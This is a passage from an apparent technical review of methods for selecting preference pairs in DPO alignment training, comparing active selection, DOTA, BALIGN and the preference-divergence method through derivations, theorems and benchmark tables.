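| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 62.3 | 64.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
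| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma 2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. It was also faster. One cycle of active selection took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice, because active selection had to score a larger pool of answers.

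Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already relevant training material, and that well-pretrained models need little more than a change of style. Either could explain why a selection rule adds little, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

### High win rates and lost ability

In the harmlessness runs with randomly chosen data and DeBERTa as the judge, Llama won 73.7% of comparisons on average, but its accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Gemma won 78.9%, and its accuracy fell by 12.4 points. A developer who looked only at the average win rate would have counted both as successes and missed the drop in accuracy.

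But those averages combine very different runs. Llama's three win rates had a standard deviation of 38.7 points, which implies that one run finished near 29% and the other two above 90%. If that low run also accounted for most of the accuracy loss, its win rate did reflect the problem. Qwen3 is better evidence that win rates can mislead, because its win rate under the same judge was consistently about 98% and its accuracy still fell by about 5 points.

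A Gemma run with Beaver as judge failed more visibly. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, and by step 500 the model returned empty answers to all 16 prompts the researchers checked, although its win rate was above 70%.

Active selection seemed to prevent such collapses in some cases. For Gemma with Beaver on harmlessness, accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random choice (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by an average of 0.06 points with active selection (standard deviation 0.36). The figures for random choice would fit two runs that barely changed and one that lost about 28 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training runs more stable, though not more efficient.

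The UltraFeedback results weaken even that conclusion. With Skywork as judge, Qwen3 and Gemma lost more than 9 points on average under both random choice and active selection, so a strong reward model did not prevent collapse either. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random choice and three times with active selection. If each case reflects a single failed run, this difference is too small to show that active selection protects a model. No combination with GPT-5 as judge lost this much, but those combinations also used a learning rate one fifth as high.

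The largest model Oh and colleagues tested had only seven billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. They also tested only one active method, which does nothing to keep the chosen prompts varied. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several alternatives, including one that combines uncertainty with prompt diversity. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the model's gradients to find pairs unlike those already labeled, and reports better results than existing methods.

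### Larger differences to choose from

Selection can beat random choice by a wide margin when the candidate answers vary more. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 models to each UltraFeedback prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers a judge model should label. They used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on the labelled pairs.

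Choosing answer pairs at random raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points. Three rules borrowed from research on dueling bandits, which studies how to find good options through pairwise comparisons, raised it by only 1.6 to 2.3 points. Two of these rules often paired one strong answer with another, which helps find the best answer but gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Two new rules instead selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality and raised the score by 12.0 and 12.7 points.

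In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one small model wrote all the answers to a prompt, so the answers probably differed less in quality. For active selection, they also measured the quality gap by the model's own implicit margin, while Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model that they updated with each batch of labels. However, getting the gains from the wider pool requires 30 models to answer every prompt.

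### DOTA: choosing prompts before writing answers

Generating answers takes up much of the compute in online training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO but requires repeated generation and labeling. BeeS, the method of Deng and colleagues, reduces only the compute used to train on the pairs, because it needs both answers before it can score a pair.

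Chi Zhang, Jiacheng Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, propose a method called DOTA that selects prompts first. It scores pairs by preference perplexity:

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

If the log-probability is −120 for the rejected answer and −150 for the chosen one, the score is 30. A high score means that the model is much more likely to write the answer that the reward model rejected. The model already computes these probabilities while writing the answers, so the score takes almost no extra compute.

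The justification starts from the DPO gradient. DOTA regularly replaces the reference model with the current one, which keeps every DPO margin near zero and every pair's weight near 0.5. Differences between pairs' gradients then depend on the gradient of the log-probability gap, and the researchers use the gap as a stand-in for the size of that gradient. This substitution is a heuristic, because the gap's value doesn't determine how steeply it changes.

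The score also depends on length. If both answers average −1 per token, but the chosen one has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the score is 200 even though the answers are equally predictable per token. The researchers deliberately left out a length correction, arguing that preferences concern whole answers.

To avoid writing answers to every prompt, DOTA first generates pairs for a random 3% of them. It uses these pairs to train an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, so that prompts likely to produce similar pairs end up close together. It then groups all the prompts into clusters and repeatedly samples from the cluster with the highest value of

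$$\text{QS}_j = \overline{\text{PFP}}_j + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{T_j + 1}}.$$

Here $\overline{\text{PFP}}_j$ is the average score of the pairs from cluster $j$ so far, $T_j$ is the number of times DOTA has sampled that cluster, and $T$ is the total over all clusters. The second term favors clusters that DOTA has rarely sampled, and $\alpha$ shrinks as sampling continues. Once DOTA has pairs for 30% of the prompts, the model trains on those pairs, and the procedure repeats for three rounds.

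The table gives results on HH, with computation in units of $10^{18}$ operations. "Benchmarks" is the average over nine tests with objective answers, and "judged" is the average score from a judge model on open-ended tasks.

| Prompts used | Computation, Llama 3 8B | Benchmarks, Llama 3 8B | Judged, Llama 3 8B | Benchmarks, Qwen3 4B | Benchmarks, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 36.7 | – | 44.3 | 41.0 |
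| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 | 49.4 | 42.9 |
| BeeS 30% | 11.3 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 44.8 |
| DOTA 30% | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| All | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 45.8 |

The threefold saving is relative to training on all the prompts. Random choice saves just as much, but DOTA scores about 3 points higher on the benchmarks and 4 to 5 points higher on the judged tasks. The scores are averages of three runs, but the researchers don't report the spread between them.

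DOTA and the active rule tested by Oh and colleagues use different information. A large absolute margin shows that the model distinguishes two answers, but not whether it orders them correctly. DOTA scores pairs after a reward model has labeled them, so it can find pairs where the model disagrees with the label, then sample more prompts of the same kind. It also doesn't have to generate answers for a large pool and discard most of them. Random choice can therefore match one selection rule and lose to another. The training setups also differed, and neither group ran the other's method, so the reason for the different results is uncertain.

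DOTA favors pairs that the model gets wrong, which seems to conflict with the evidence for keeping easy pairs. Fresh labels from a strong reward model may explain this, because they make a difficult pair less likely to be a labeling mistake. DOTA still outperformed random choice with a weaker reward model, scoring 59.7 against 56.3 on the judged tasks for Llama, so it doesn't seem to need the best available labels.

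### Pairs that make a model forget

General ability can also decline without a collapse, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 43,835 of their HH helpfulness pairs. Its score on school mathematics fell from 84.9% to 76.3%, and its score on following explicit instructions fell from 80.6% to 70.7%. Its general knowledge score fell by less than 3 points.

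Their method, BALIGN, looks for pairs that cause such losses or teach little, using three features. The first is the reference margin $\Delta p$, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, before preference training. Huang and colleagues use the same quantity, multiplied by a constant, in their alignment potential. If $\Delta p$ is large and positive, the model already favors the chosen answer, and further training changes its parameters for little benefit. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing preference. BALIGN therefore assigns the risk score

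$$s = \alpha \max(0, -\Delta p) + (1-\alpha)\max(0, \Delta p).$$

For Llama, $\alpha$ is 0.25, so a margin of +0.4 has a risk of 0.3 and a margin of −0.4 has a risk of 0.1.

The second feature is the difference in length between the two answers. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\bar\ell$ the answers' mean length and $\Delta\ell$ their difference in length. The implicit margin then splits into two parts:

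$$m_{\text{im}} = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

Only the second part reflects a preference between the answers' tokens. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one and training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, the margin grows by 2 without any such preference.

The third feature is how closely the wording of a prompt and its chosen answer resembles a sample of general-ability data. BALIGN measures this with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones.

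Kim and colleagues sorted HH pairs into fifths by each feature and trained Llama on each fifth separately. "Ability lost" is the average drop in points across five benchmarks. "Preference gain" is the increase in the share of test pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Feature | Ability lost, lowest-risk fifth | Ability lost, highest-risk fifth | Preference gain, lowest-risk fifth | Preference gain, highest-risk fifth |
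|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Similar wording | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The first two features track forgetting, as the theory predicts, but the third, similar wording, does not. Kim and colleagues expected it to interfere with existing abilities. However, a model trained on the highest-risk fifth of the data lost no more ability than one trained on the lowest-risk fifth, and only learned less about the preferences.

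BALIGN scales the three risk scores to between 0 and 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on the third, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. This takes at most one pass of the reference model over the data. The main experiment kept 5% of the pairs, a little over 2,000 per task. Each cell in the table gives the ability lost, then the preference gain. Preference divergence is Zhang and colleagues' rule of favoring pairs on which the aspects agree.

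| Pairs used for DPO | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 5.4 / 3.8 | 5.4 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.5 / 8.1 |
| Random | 2.1 / 3.2 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 3.5 |
| Selective DPO | 5.2 / 5.6 | 5.4 / 10.5 | 2.2 / 3.4 | 3.4 / 8.9 |
| BeeS | 3.5 / 4.4 | 3.0 / 9.4 | 1.2 / 2.9 | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Preference divergence | 4.2 / 4.6 | 3.3 / 9.7 | 1.5 / 3.5 | 0.7 / 5.4 |
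| BALIGN | 0.9 / 4.6 | 0.9 / 10.8 | 0.4 / 3.4 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

Models trained on pairs chosen by Selective DPO, BeeS or preference divergence learned more about the preferences than models trained on randomly chosen pairs, but they lost at least as much general ability in every setting. Llama lost about as much ability with Selective DPO on 5% of the pairs as with ordinary DPO on all of them, so training on fewer pairs does not necessarily prevent forgetting. In all four settings, models trained with BALIGN lost the least general ability and learned slightly more about the preferences than models trained on all the data.

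A developer could also protect general ability by raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model. Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, and BALIGN offered a better trade-off than the other methods across that range.

The preference gain is a limited measure because it tests how well a model ranks existing answers, not how well it writes new ones. It also compares the answers' total probabilities, which depend on length. The researchers tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, which gave it extra information. They report no repeated training runs, so small differences, such as 0.9 versus 1.1 points of lost ability for Llama on harmlessness, may be due to chance.

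DOTA favors pairs that BALIGN would often reject, those where the model strongly prefers the rejected answer or the chosen answer is much longer. Yet with DOTA, all three models improved on all nine objective benchmarks. One reason may be that DOTA's models wrote both answers, so learning to prefer one over the other required smaller changes to the models. They also had less ability to lose. DOTA's Llama model started at 40.8% on the school mathematics test, less than half the score of the model that Kim and colleagues used.

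## Selecting pairs on which the aspects agree: the preference divergence method

Preference divergence selects pairs using labels for separate aspects, while the other rules that Kim and colleagues compared with BALIGN need only an overall label. Zhang and colleagues designed it for datasets in which each pair is labeled for just one aspect. For example, one annotator might have compared two answers for honesty, and another might have compared two different answers for helpfulness. Pooling such labels mixes several standards, so some of the labels favor the answer that is worse overall. The method estimates how the two answers in each pair compare on the aspects that nobody judged, then keeps the pairs where these estimates most strongly support the label.

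### From the mean reward to a loss

The derivation follows that of DPO but replaces the single reward with the mean of several. Let $\kappa$ be the number of aspects and $r_k(x,y)$ the reward for aspect $k$. The ideal model maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{k} r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ again sets its weight.

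Taking the mean weights all aspects equally and lets a high rating on one aspect offset a low rating on another. Zhang and colleagues mention other options for future work, such as unequal weights or maximizing the reward for the worst aspect. The choice can change which answer wins. In the invented ratings for the Moon prompt, the correct explanation has the higher mean, but both answers have a lowest rating of 2, so they would tie under a worst-aspect rule.

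As in DPO, the best model has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa\beta}\sum_{k} r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The paper's appendix omits the exponential from this formula but includes it in the definition of $Z(x)$. The formula needs the exponential because rewards can be negative but probabilities can't, and Rafailov and colleagues include it in the original DPO derivation. The omission is harmless, since the next step takes the logarithm correctly.

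That step gives the sum of the rewards in terms of the answer's log-ratio $h(y)$:

$$\sum_{k} r_k(x,y) = \kappa\beta\, h(y) + \kappa\beta \log Z(x).$$

The model's probabilities therefore determine the total reward, but not how it divides among the aspects. Moving every aspect except $k$ to the other side isolates the one that the annotator judged:

$$r_k(x,y) = \kappa\beta\, h(y) + \kappa\beta\log Z(x) - \sum_{k' \neq k} r_{k'}(x,y).$$

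As in DPO, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between the two answers' rewards, which leaves

$$r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l) = \kappa m + \text{PD}, \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k}\big[r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the margin inside the ordinary DPO loss. PD, the preference divergence, is the combined reward gap on all the other aspects with its sign reversed. It is negative when the other aspects favor the chosen answer on balance and positive when they favor the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is then

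$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\kappa m + \text{PD}).$$

With a single aspect, PD is zero and this is the DPO loss.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the loss direct multi-preference optimization (DMPO) in *Beyond Single*, the preprint of the paper. The final text calls it direct fine-grained preference optimization (DFPO), but its result tables still use DMPO.

The loss itself is older than either name. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived a version with a separate weight $w_k$ for each aspect:

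$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[m - \sum_{k'\neq k} w_{k'}\big(r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

If every weight is $1/\kappa$, this is the DFPO loss. Zhou and colleagues wanted to vary the weights to train a range of models, some more helpful and some more cautious, for users with different priorities. Zhang and colleagues add the idea of using the extra term to choose data.

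### How agreement changes a pair's weight

In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-m)$. In DFPO it is $\sigma(-\kappa m - \text{PD})$, apart from a factor of $\kappa$ that is the same for every pair. The table shows the DFPO weight for three pairs, each with four aspects and a margin $m$ of 0.2. Ordinary DPO would give all three a weight of 0.45.

| The other three aspects | PD | $\kappa m + \text{PD}$ | Weight |
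|---|---|---|---|
| Each favors the chosen answer by 0.8 | −2.4 | −1.6 | 0.83 |
| They cancel out | 0 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Each favors the rejected answer by 0.8 | +2.4 | 3.2 | 0.04 |

The loss is largest for the pair on which all the aspects agree because $\kappa m$, here 0.8, is the model's estimate of the chosen answer's lead summed over all four aspects. If the other three aspects already give the chosen answer a lead of 2.4, the model's total implies that the fourth favors the rejected answer by 1.6. The label contradicts this, so the model needs a large correction. If the other three put the chosen answer 2.4 behind, the fourth must favor it by 3.2 to produce a total of 0.8. This agrees strongly with the label, so the model needs little correction.

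Whether the pair of Moon answers is worth keeping can depend on which aspect supplied the label. If the annotator judged instruction following, the wrong one-sentence answer is chosen even though the correct explanation is better on the other three aspects, so PD is positive and the pair gets a low weight. If the annotator judged truthfulness, the correct explanation is chosen. It is also better on honesty and helpfulness and worse only on instruction following, so PD can be negative and the pair worth keeping.

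However, DFPO never reverses a label, so even with a PD of +2.4, the update moves the model slightly toward the wrong explanation. A developer who had ratings for all four aspects could do better by relabeling the pair to prefer the response with the higher mean rating, as Argilla did with UltraFeedback.

### Why select pairs instead of training on this loss

Nobody knows the true aspect rewards, so training with DFPO requires reward models to estimate PD for every pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in these estimates may harm training. They also point out that pairs with low weights still take computing time and influence the model. They therefore use PD only to decide which pairs to keep, and train on those with ordinary DPO.

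Selection needs the same estimates, so it saves compute only by shortening the main training run. In the reported tests, DFPO on the full dataset took 42.4 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for ordinary DPO. Selecting 30% of the pairs and training on them took 18.6 GPU hours, including about 8.5 for the selection.

The argument about errors is reasonable but not decisive. An error in PD affects selection only if it moves a pair across the cut-off, whereas in DFPO every error changes a weight. But an error that does cross the cut-off has a larger effect, because the whole pair is wrongly kept or dropped. The loss also does not seem to be inherently unstable. Zhou and colleagues found that their version trained much like DPO, although most of their experiments combined only two objectives. Weighting can also work with an overall label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) keeps every pair and multiplies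 each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on a reward model's margin.

### Two theorems about the best subset

To justify the selection rule, Zhang and colleagues ask which subset of a given size, when used to train a model with ordinary DPO, gives the lowest DFPO loss on the full dataset. An exact solution would require a training run for every possible subset, so they prove bounds on the loss instead.

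Suppose that after training, the margins of all selected pairs lie between $c_1$ and $c_2$. On the pairs left out, the average margin is at most $c_0$ and the average of $-\log\sigma(\kappa m)$ is at most $l_1$. Write $\mathbb{E}_S$ for an average over the selected pairs, $\mathbb{E}_R$ for an average over the rest, and $\lambda$ for the selection budget. According to the first theorem, the DFPO loss then lies between

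$$L_{\text{low}} = -\lambda\log\sigma\big(\kappa c_2 + \mathbb{E}_S[\text{PD}]\big) - (1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(\kappa c_0 + \mathbb{E}_R[\text{PD}]\big)$$

and

$$L_{\text{up}} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log\sigma(\kappa c_1 + \text{PD})\big] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\log\sigma(\text{PD})\big] + (1-\lambda)\,l_1.$$

The second theorem concerns which subset makes these bounds smallest. If every aspect reward lies between 0 and $\mathbf{r}$, and

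$$\frac{2(\kappa-1)}{\kappa}\,\mathbf{r} \le c_2 - c_0,$$

then keeping the pairs with the most negative PD minimizes both bounds. The proof in the appendix uses the opposite sign convention, so the "largest" values there are the most negative ones in the main text.

A dataset of two pairs with four aspects shows why the method selects pairs on which the aspects agree. The aspects agree on one pair, which has a PD of −2.4, and conflict on the other, which has a PD of +2.4. The developer can train on only one pair. If training raises that pair's margin from 0 to 0.2 and leaves the other's at 0, the average DFPO loss falls from 1.29 to 0.94 when the developer trains on the pair whose aspects agree, but only to 1.26 with the conflicting pair. The same increase in margin reduces the loss more when PD is negative because the loss is steeper there.

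The theorems prove less than this example suggests, because they show only that the method minimizes bounds on the loss, not the loss itself. A low lower bound means only that the loss could be low. The upper bound guarantees a maximum loss, but it is loose. In the two-pair example, it is 1.28 for the better choice, slightly above the actual loss of 1.26 for the worse one, so the bound alone wouldn't show which choice was better.

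A more serious limitation is that the proof holds $c_0$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $l_1$ fixed whichever subset the developer selects. The two-pair example similarly assumes that each pair would gain the same 0.2 from training and that neither would affect the other. In real training, a model that learns from one pair also changes its margins on similar pairs. Selection depends on this effect, since a model trained on 30% of the data is useful only if what it learns carries over to the rest. The theorems have no term for the effect, so under them ten near-copies of an agreeing pair would be ten good choices, even if one copy taught the model most of what the other nine contain.

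The effect could also help the rule. Training on pairs with broad agreement probably raises the margins of similar pairs that the rule left out, and a higher margin lowers the DFPO loss most on those pairs. But this is a conjecture about how models generalize, and it needs experimental testing.

The proof of the upper bound also requires $c_1$ to be positive, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. This means the trained model must rank the chosen answer first in every selected pair. Among thousands of pairs, some of them mislabeled, a few will almost certainly have negative margins. The argument then reverses, and the upper bound is smallest for the pairs with the most positive PD. An argument based on typical margins instead of the lowest one might avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues don't give one.

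The condition on $c_2$, described as mild in the paper, is easy to meet. With four aspects and rewards between 0 and 1, $c_2$ must exceed $c_0$ by at least 1.5. Because $c_2$ is only an upper bound on the margins, any larger value also works, though this loosens the lower bound. The printed proof omits $c_0$ from the lower bound, but restoring it gives exactly the stated condition.

Overall, the theorems give a plausible reason to prefer pairs with negative PD but don't establish that this is the best choice.

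### The selection algorithm

In practice, the method has five steps:

1. Group the pairs by the aspect that supplied each label.
2. Train a small reward model to predict the labels for each aspect.
3. Use each aspect's reward model to score the pairs labeled for the other aspects.
4. Put the reward gaps on a common scale, add them up for each pair and reverse the sign to get PD.
5. Keep the pairs with the most negative PD and train on them with ordinary DPO.

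Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's ratings to simulate a dataset with one label per pair. For each prompt, they paired the answer with the highest mean rating across the four aspects with a random other answer. They then drew one aspect at random for each pair and used its ratings to label one answer as chosen. The selection of pairs therefore depends on all four ratings, which a developer with one label per pair would not have.

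For the reward models, they started from a Llama model with three billion parameters, compared with eight billion for the model they aligned. They fine-tuned it on example answers and then trained it for one pass on 30% of the preference data. A single model serves as all four reward models by receiving a different system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, for each aspect. The truthfulness prompt calls for verifiable facts and no speculation, and the instruction-following prompt calls for attention to format, length and tone. Oddly, these prompts describe an assistant that has the desired quality rather than a judge assessing it. The model presumably learns to judge mostly from Bradley–Terry training on each aspect's labels.

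If an annotator compared two answers for honesty, the reward models for helpfulness, instruction following and truthfulness each score both answers. The honesty model is not used, because the pair already has a label for honesty. A wrong honesty label can still show up in the result if the other three models favor the rejected answer.

### Putting the aspects on one scale

Reward models can produce gaps of very different sizes, and the one with the largest gaps would dominate a simple sum. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each gap $g_k$ by a typical large gap for the same aspect and cap the result:

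$$\tilde g_k = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{g_k}{q_k},\, -1,\, 1\Big), \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\tilde g_{k'}.$$

The divisor $q_k$ is a high quantile of the gaps' absolute sizes. The paper uses the 0.98 quantile, so only the largest 2% of gaps for an aspect exceed the cap.

Suppose the honesty pair has a gap of 3.6 for helpfulness, 1.6 for instruction following and 2.1 for truthfulness, and the divisors are 4, 2 and 3. The scaled gaps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so PD is −2.4, close to the lowest possible value of −3 for four aspects. Zhang and colleagues found that most pairs have a positive or only slightly negative PD, so a budget of 30% probably includes many pairs with fairly weak agreement.

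This scaling departs from the derivation, where a larger gap means annotators agree more often on the better answer. If annotators judged one aspect almost at random, its reward model would learn gaps close to zero, and without the scaling the aspect would rightly have little effect on PD. Dividing by a quantile stretches those gaps to the same range as the other aspects' gaps, so an aspect with unreliable labels has as much influence as one with reliable labels.

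### Two corrections for length

Zhang and colleagues try in two ways to keep the reward models' length bias out of the selection.

One is length-balanced sampling, which changes the mix of pairs used to train the reward models. Let $f^+$ be the share of an aspect's pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f^-$ the share in which it is shorter. The sampled share of the former is

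$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls the balance. If 70% of the chosen answers are longer and $\tau$ is 1, the sampled share is about 60%. In a sample of 3,000 pairs, this means about 1,800 with a longer chosen answer and 1,200 with a shorter one. A higher temperature brings the split closer to half and half. A very low one would make the imbalance worse: at $\tau = 0.1$, the share would rise to 98%.

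The other correction is a length penalty. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the length of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\rho$ a small constant. The reward model's loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \rho\,\Delta\ell\big),$$

and the algorithm subtracts the same $\rho\,\Delta\ell$ from the reward gap when it scores a pair. Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.001, so a chosen answer that is 200 tokens longer has a penalty of 0.2.

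These two subtractions tend to cancel out. Suppose the labels for such pairs imply a reward gap of 1. To match them after subtracting 0.2, the reward model must learn a gap of 1.2. Subtracting 0.2 again during scoring brings the gap back to 1, the same as without a penalty. The penalty can therefore have an effect only if the reward model doesn't fully learn to compensate, which is possible after one pass over a sample of the data. Adding the length term during training and leaving it out during scoring would be a more direct correction. The reward model would then learn a gap of 0.8 for these pairs, with length accounting for the other 0.2.

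Tests with different penalties are consistent with this cancellation. For models trained on HelpSteer pairs, the win rate stayed between 7.4% and 7.7% as $\rho$ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. When $\rho$ is 0.1, a difference of 200 tokens means a penalty of 20, which would overwhelm any difference in quality if the reward model did not compensate. Without a penalty, the win rate was 6.9%. The difference from the penalized runs may reflect a small benefit from incomplete compensation, or chance. Length-balanced sampling avoids this flaw because it changes which labels the reward model learns from.

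### Why no extra labels are needed

Labeling 60,000 pairs for all four aspects would take 240,000 judgments. With preference divergence, annotators make 60,000, one per pair, and the reward models predict the rest. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels from one group of pairs thus helps to check the honesty labels on another.

This works only if each reward model's predictions are accurate on pairs it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues checked the predictions against UltraFeedback's ratings and report that disagreements were generally uncommon, even in datasets where many labels conflicted with overall quality. They attribute this to narrow criteria being easier to learn than a broad one. The overlap between GPT-4's aspect ratings may also help, since a model that has learned which answers make a good general impression would predict all four ratings fairly well.

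Even with the check, the reward models may be inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a strong language model could instead rate every pair on every aspect, at a higher cost. For iterative DPO, they propose updating the reward models along with the language model.

### How this resembles choosing large margins

The negative of PD is the sum of three external margins, one for each aspect that the annotator did not judge. Selecting the pairs with the most negative PD therefore selects those with the largest combined margin, much as Deng and colleagues select pairs with a large margin from a general reward model. If all the aspect models gave the same scores, PD would rank pairs as a single reward model does, except for ties created by the cap.

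The rankings differ when the gaps differ across aspects. Preference divergence leaves out the aspect behind the label, so a large gap on that aspect alone can't get a pair selected. The cap also limits how much any other aspect can contribute. For example, a plain sum would rank a pair with uncapped gaps of 3, 0 and 0 above a pair with gaps of 0.7 on all three aspects, by 3 to 2.1. With the cap, the first pair's total falls to 1, so the second pair ranks higher. The cap probably changes few selections, since only the largest 2% of an aspect's gaps exceed it.

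Despite its name, the PD score measures net support for a label, not whether the aspects agree unanimously. Scaled gaps of 1, 1 and −0.4 give a PD of −1.6, while three gaps of 0.5 give −1.5. The rule would therefore keep the first pair before the second, even though the rejected answer in the first pair scores higher on one aspect. BeeS is stricter in this respect, because a strongly negative margin from either of its sources practically rules a pair out. A developer who wanted unanimity could instead rank pairs by their smallest gap, but a single inaccurate reward model could then exclude a good pair.

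PD also can't distinguish a labeling error from a real trade-off between aspects, so the rule discards both. Because PD is so close to an ordinary reward margin, an improvement over random selection would not show that the aspect labels helped. Testing that requires a comparison with a single reward model trained on the same labels, but without the information about which aspect each label describes.

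## What the tests of preference divergence show

Zhang and colleagues compared preference divergence with a filter that uses a single "unified" reward model, trained on the pooled labels for all aspects. This comparison can separate the effect of selection from the effect of aspect labels. On UltraFeedback with a Llama model, the unified filter achieved most of preference divergence's gain in raw win rate over random selection. Aspect labels may explain some of the remaining gain, but so may the corrections for answer length, which the unified filter apparently did not use.

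### Two datasets with one label per pair

The tests used 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback and 18,010 from HelpSteer, each labeled on one randomly drawn aspect. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on example answers before training them on preference pairs. The selection budget was 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs (about 19,000) and 50% of the HelpSteer pairs (about 9,000).

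They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of the standard GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Deng and colleagues. They also ran a pairwise test on 1,030 prompts from five collections, in which a Qwen model compared each trained model's responses with those of a baseline trained on the full dataset with overall labels. A win score of 1.00 means parity with that baseline. The paper's error margins for the win scores match the spread between the five prompt collections and don't indicate how much a result would change if training were repeated.

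The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama on UltraFeedback, in percent, with computing time rounded to whole hours.

| Training data | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.08 | 14.00 | 0 |
| All pairs | 15.18 | 21.14 | 34 |
| Random 30% | 14.72 | 19.56 | 10 |
| 30% chosen by one unified reward model | 19.64 | 23.34 | 16 |
| 30% chosen by preference divergence | 21.00 | 26.11 | 19 |
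| All pairs, trained with the DFPO loss | 19.42 | 24.73 | 42 |

Selecting pairs by preference divergence beat training on all pairs by 5.8 points in raw win rate and 5.0 points after length correction, with a little over half the computing time. On HelpSteer, it raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 9.97% to 12.13% but saved little time, taking 8.7 GPU hours compared with 10.0 for ordinary DPO on the full dataset. Training the reward models and scoring the pairs took about 3.7 of the 8.7 hours.

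Aspect labels also worked about as well as overall labels without any data selection. Llama reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.96% when trained on all the UltraFeedback pairs with overall labels, slightly lower than with the pooled single-aspect labels. On HelpSteer, the two kinds of label gave almost the same result. However, only 10% of the labels in this version of UltraFeedback conflict with the overall preference, and pooled labels do much worse when there are more conflicts.

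### Splitting the gain

Filtering with one reward model raised the raw win rate 4.9 points above random selection, and preference divergence added another 1.4. About 78% of the total gain therefore came without treating the aspects separately. After length correction, the two gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points, so filtering with one reward model accounted for 58% of the total.

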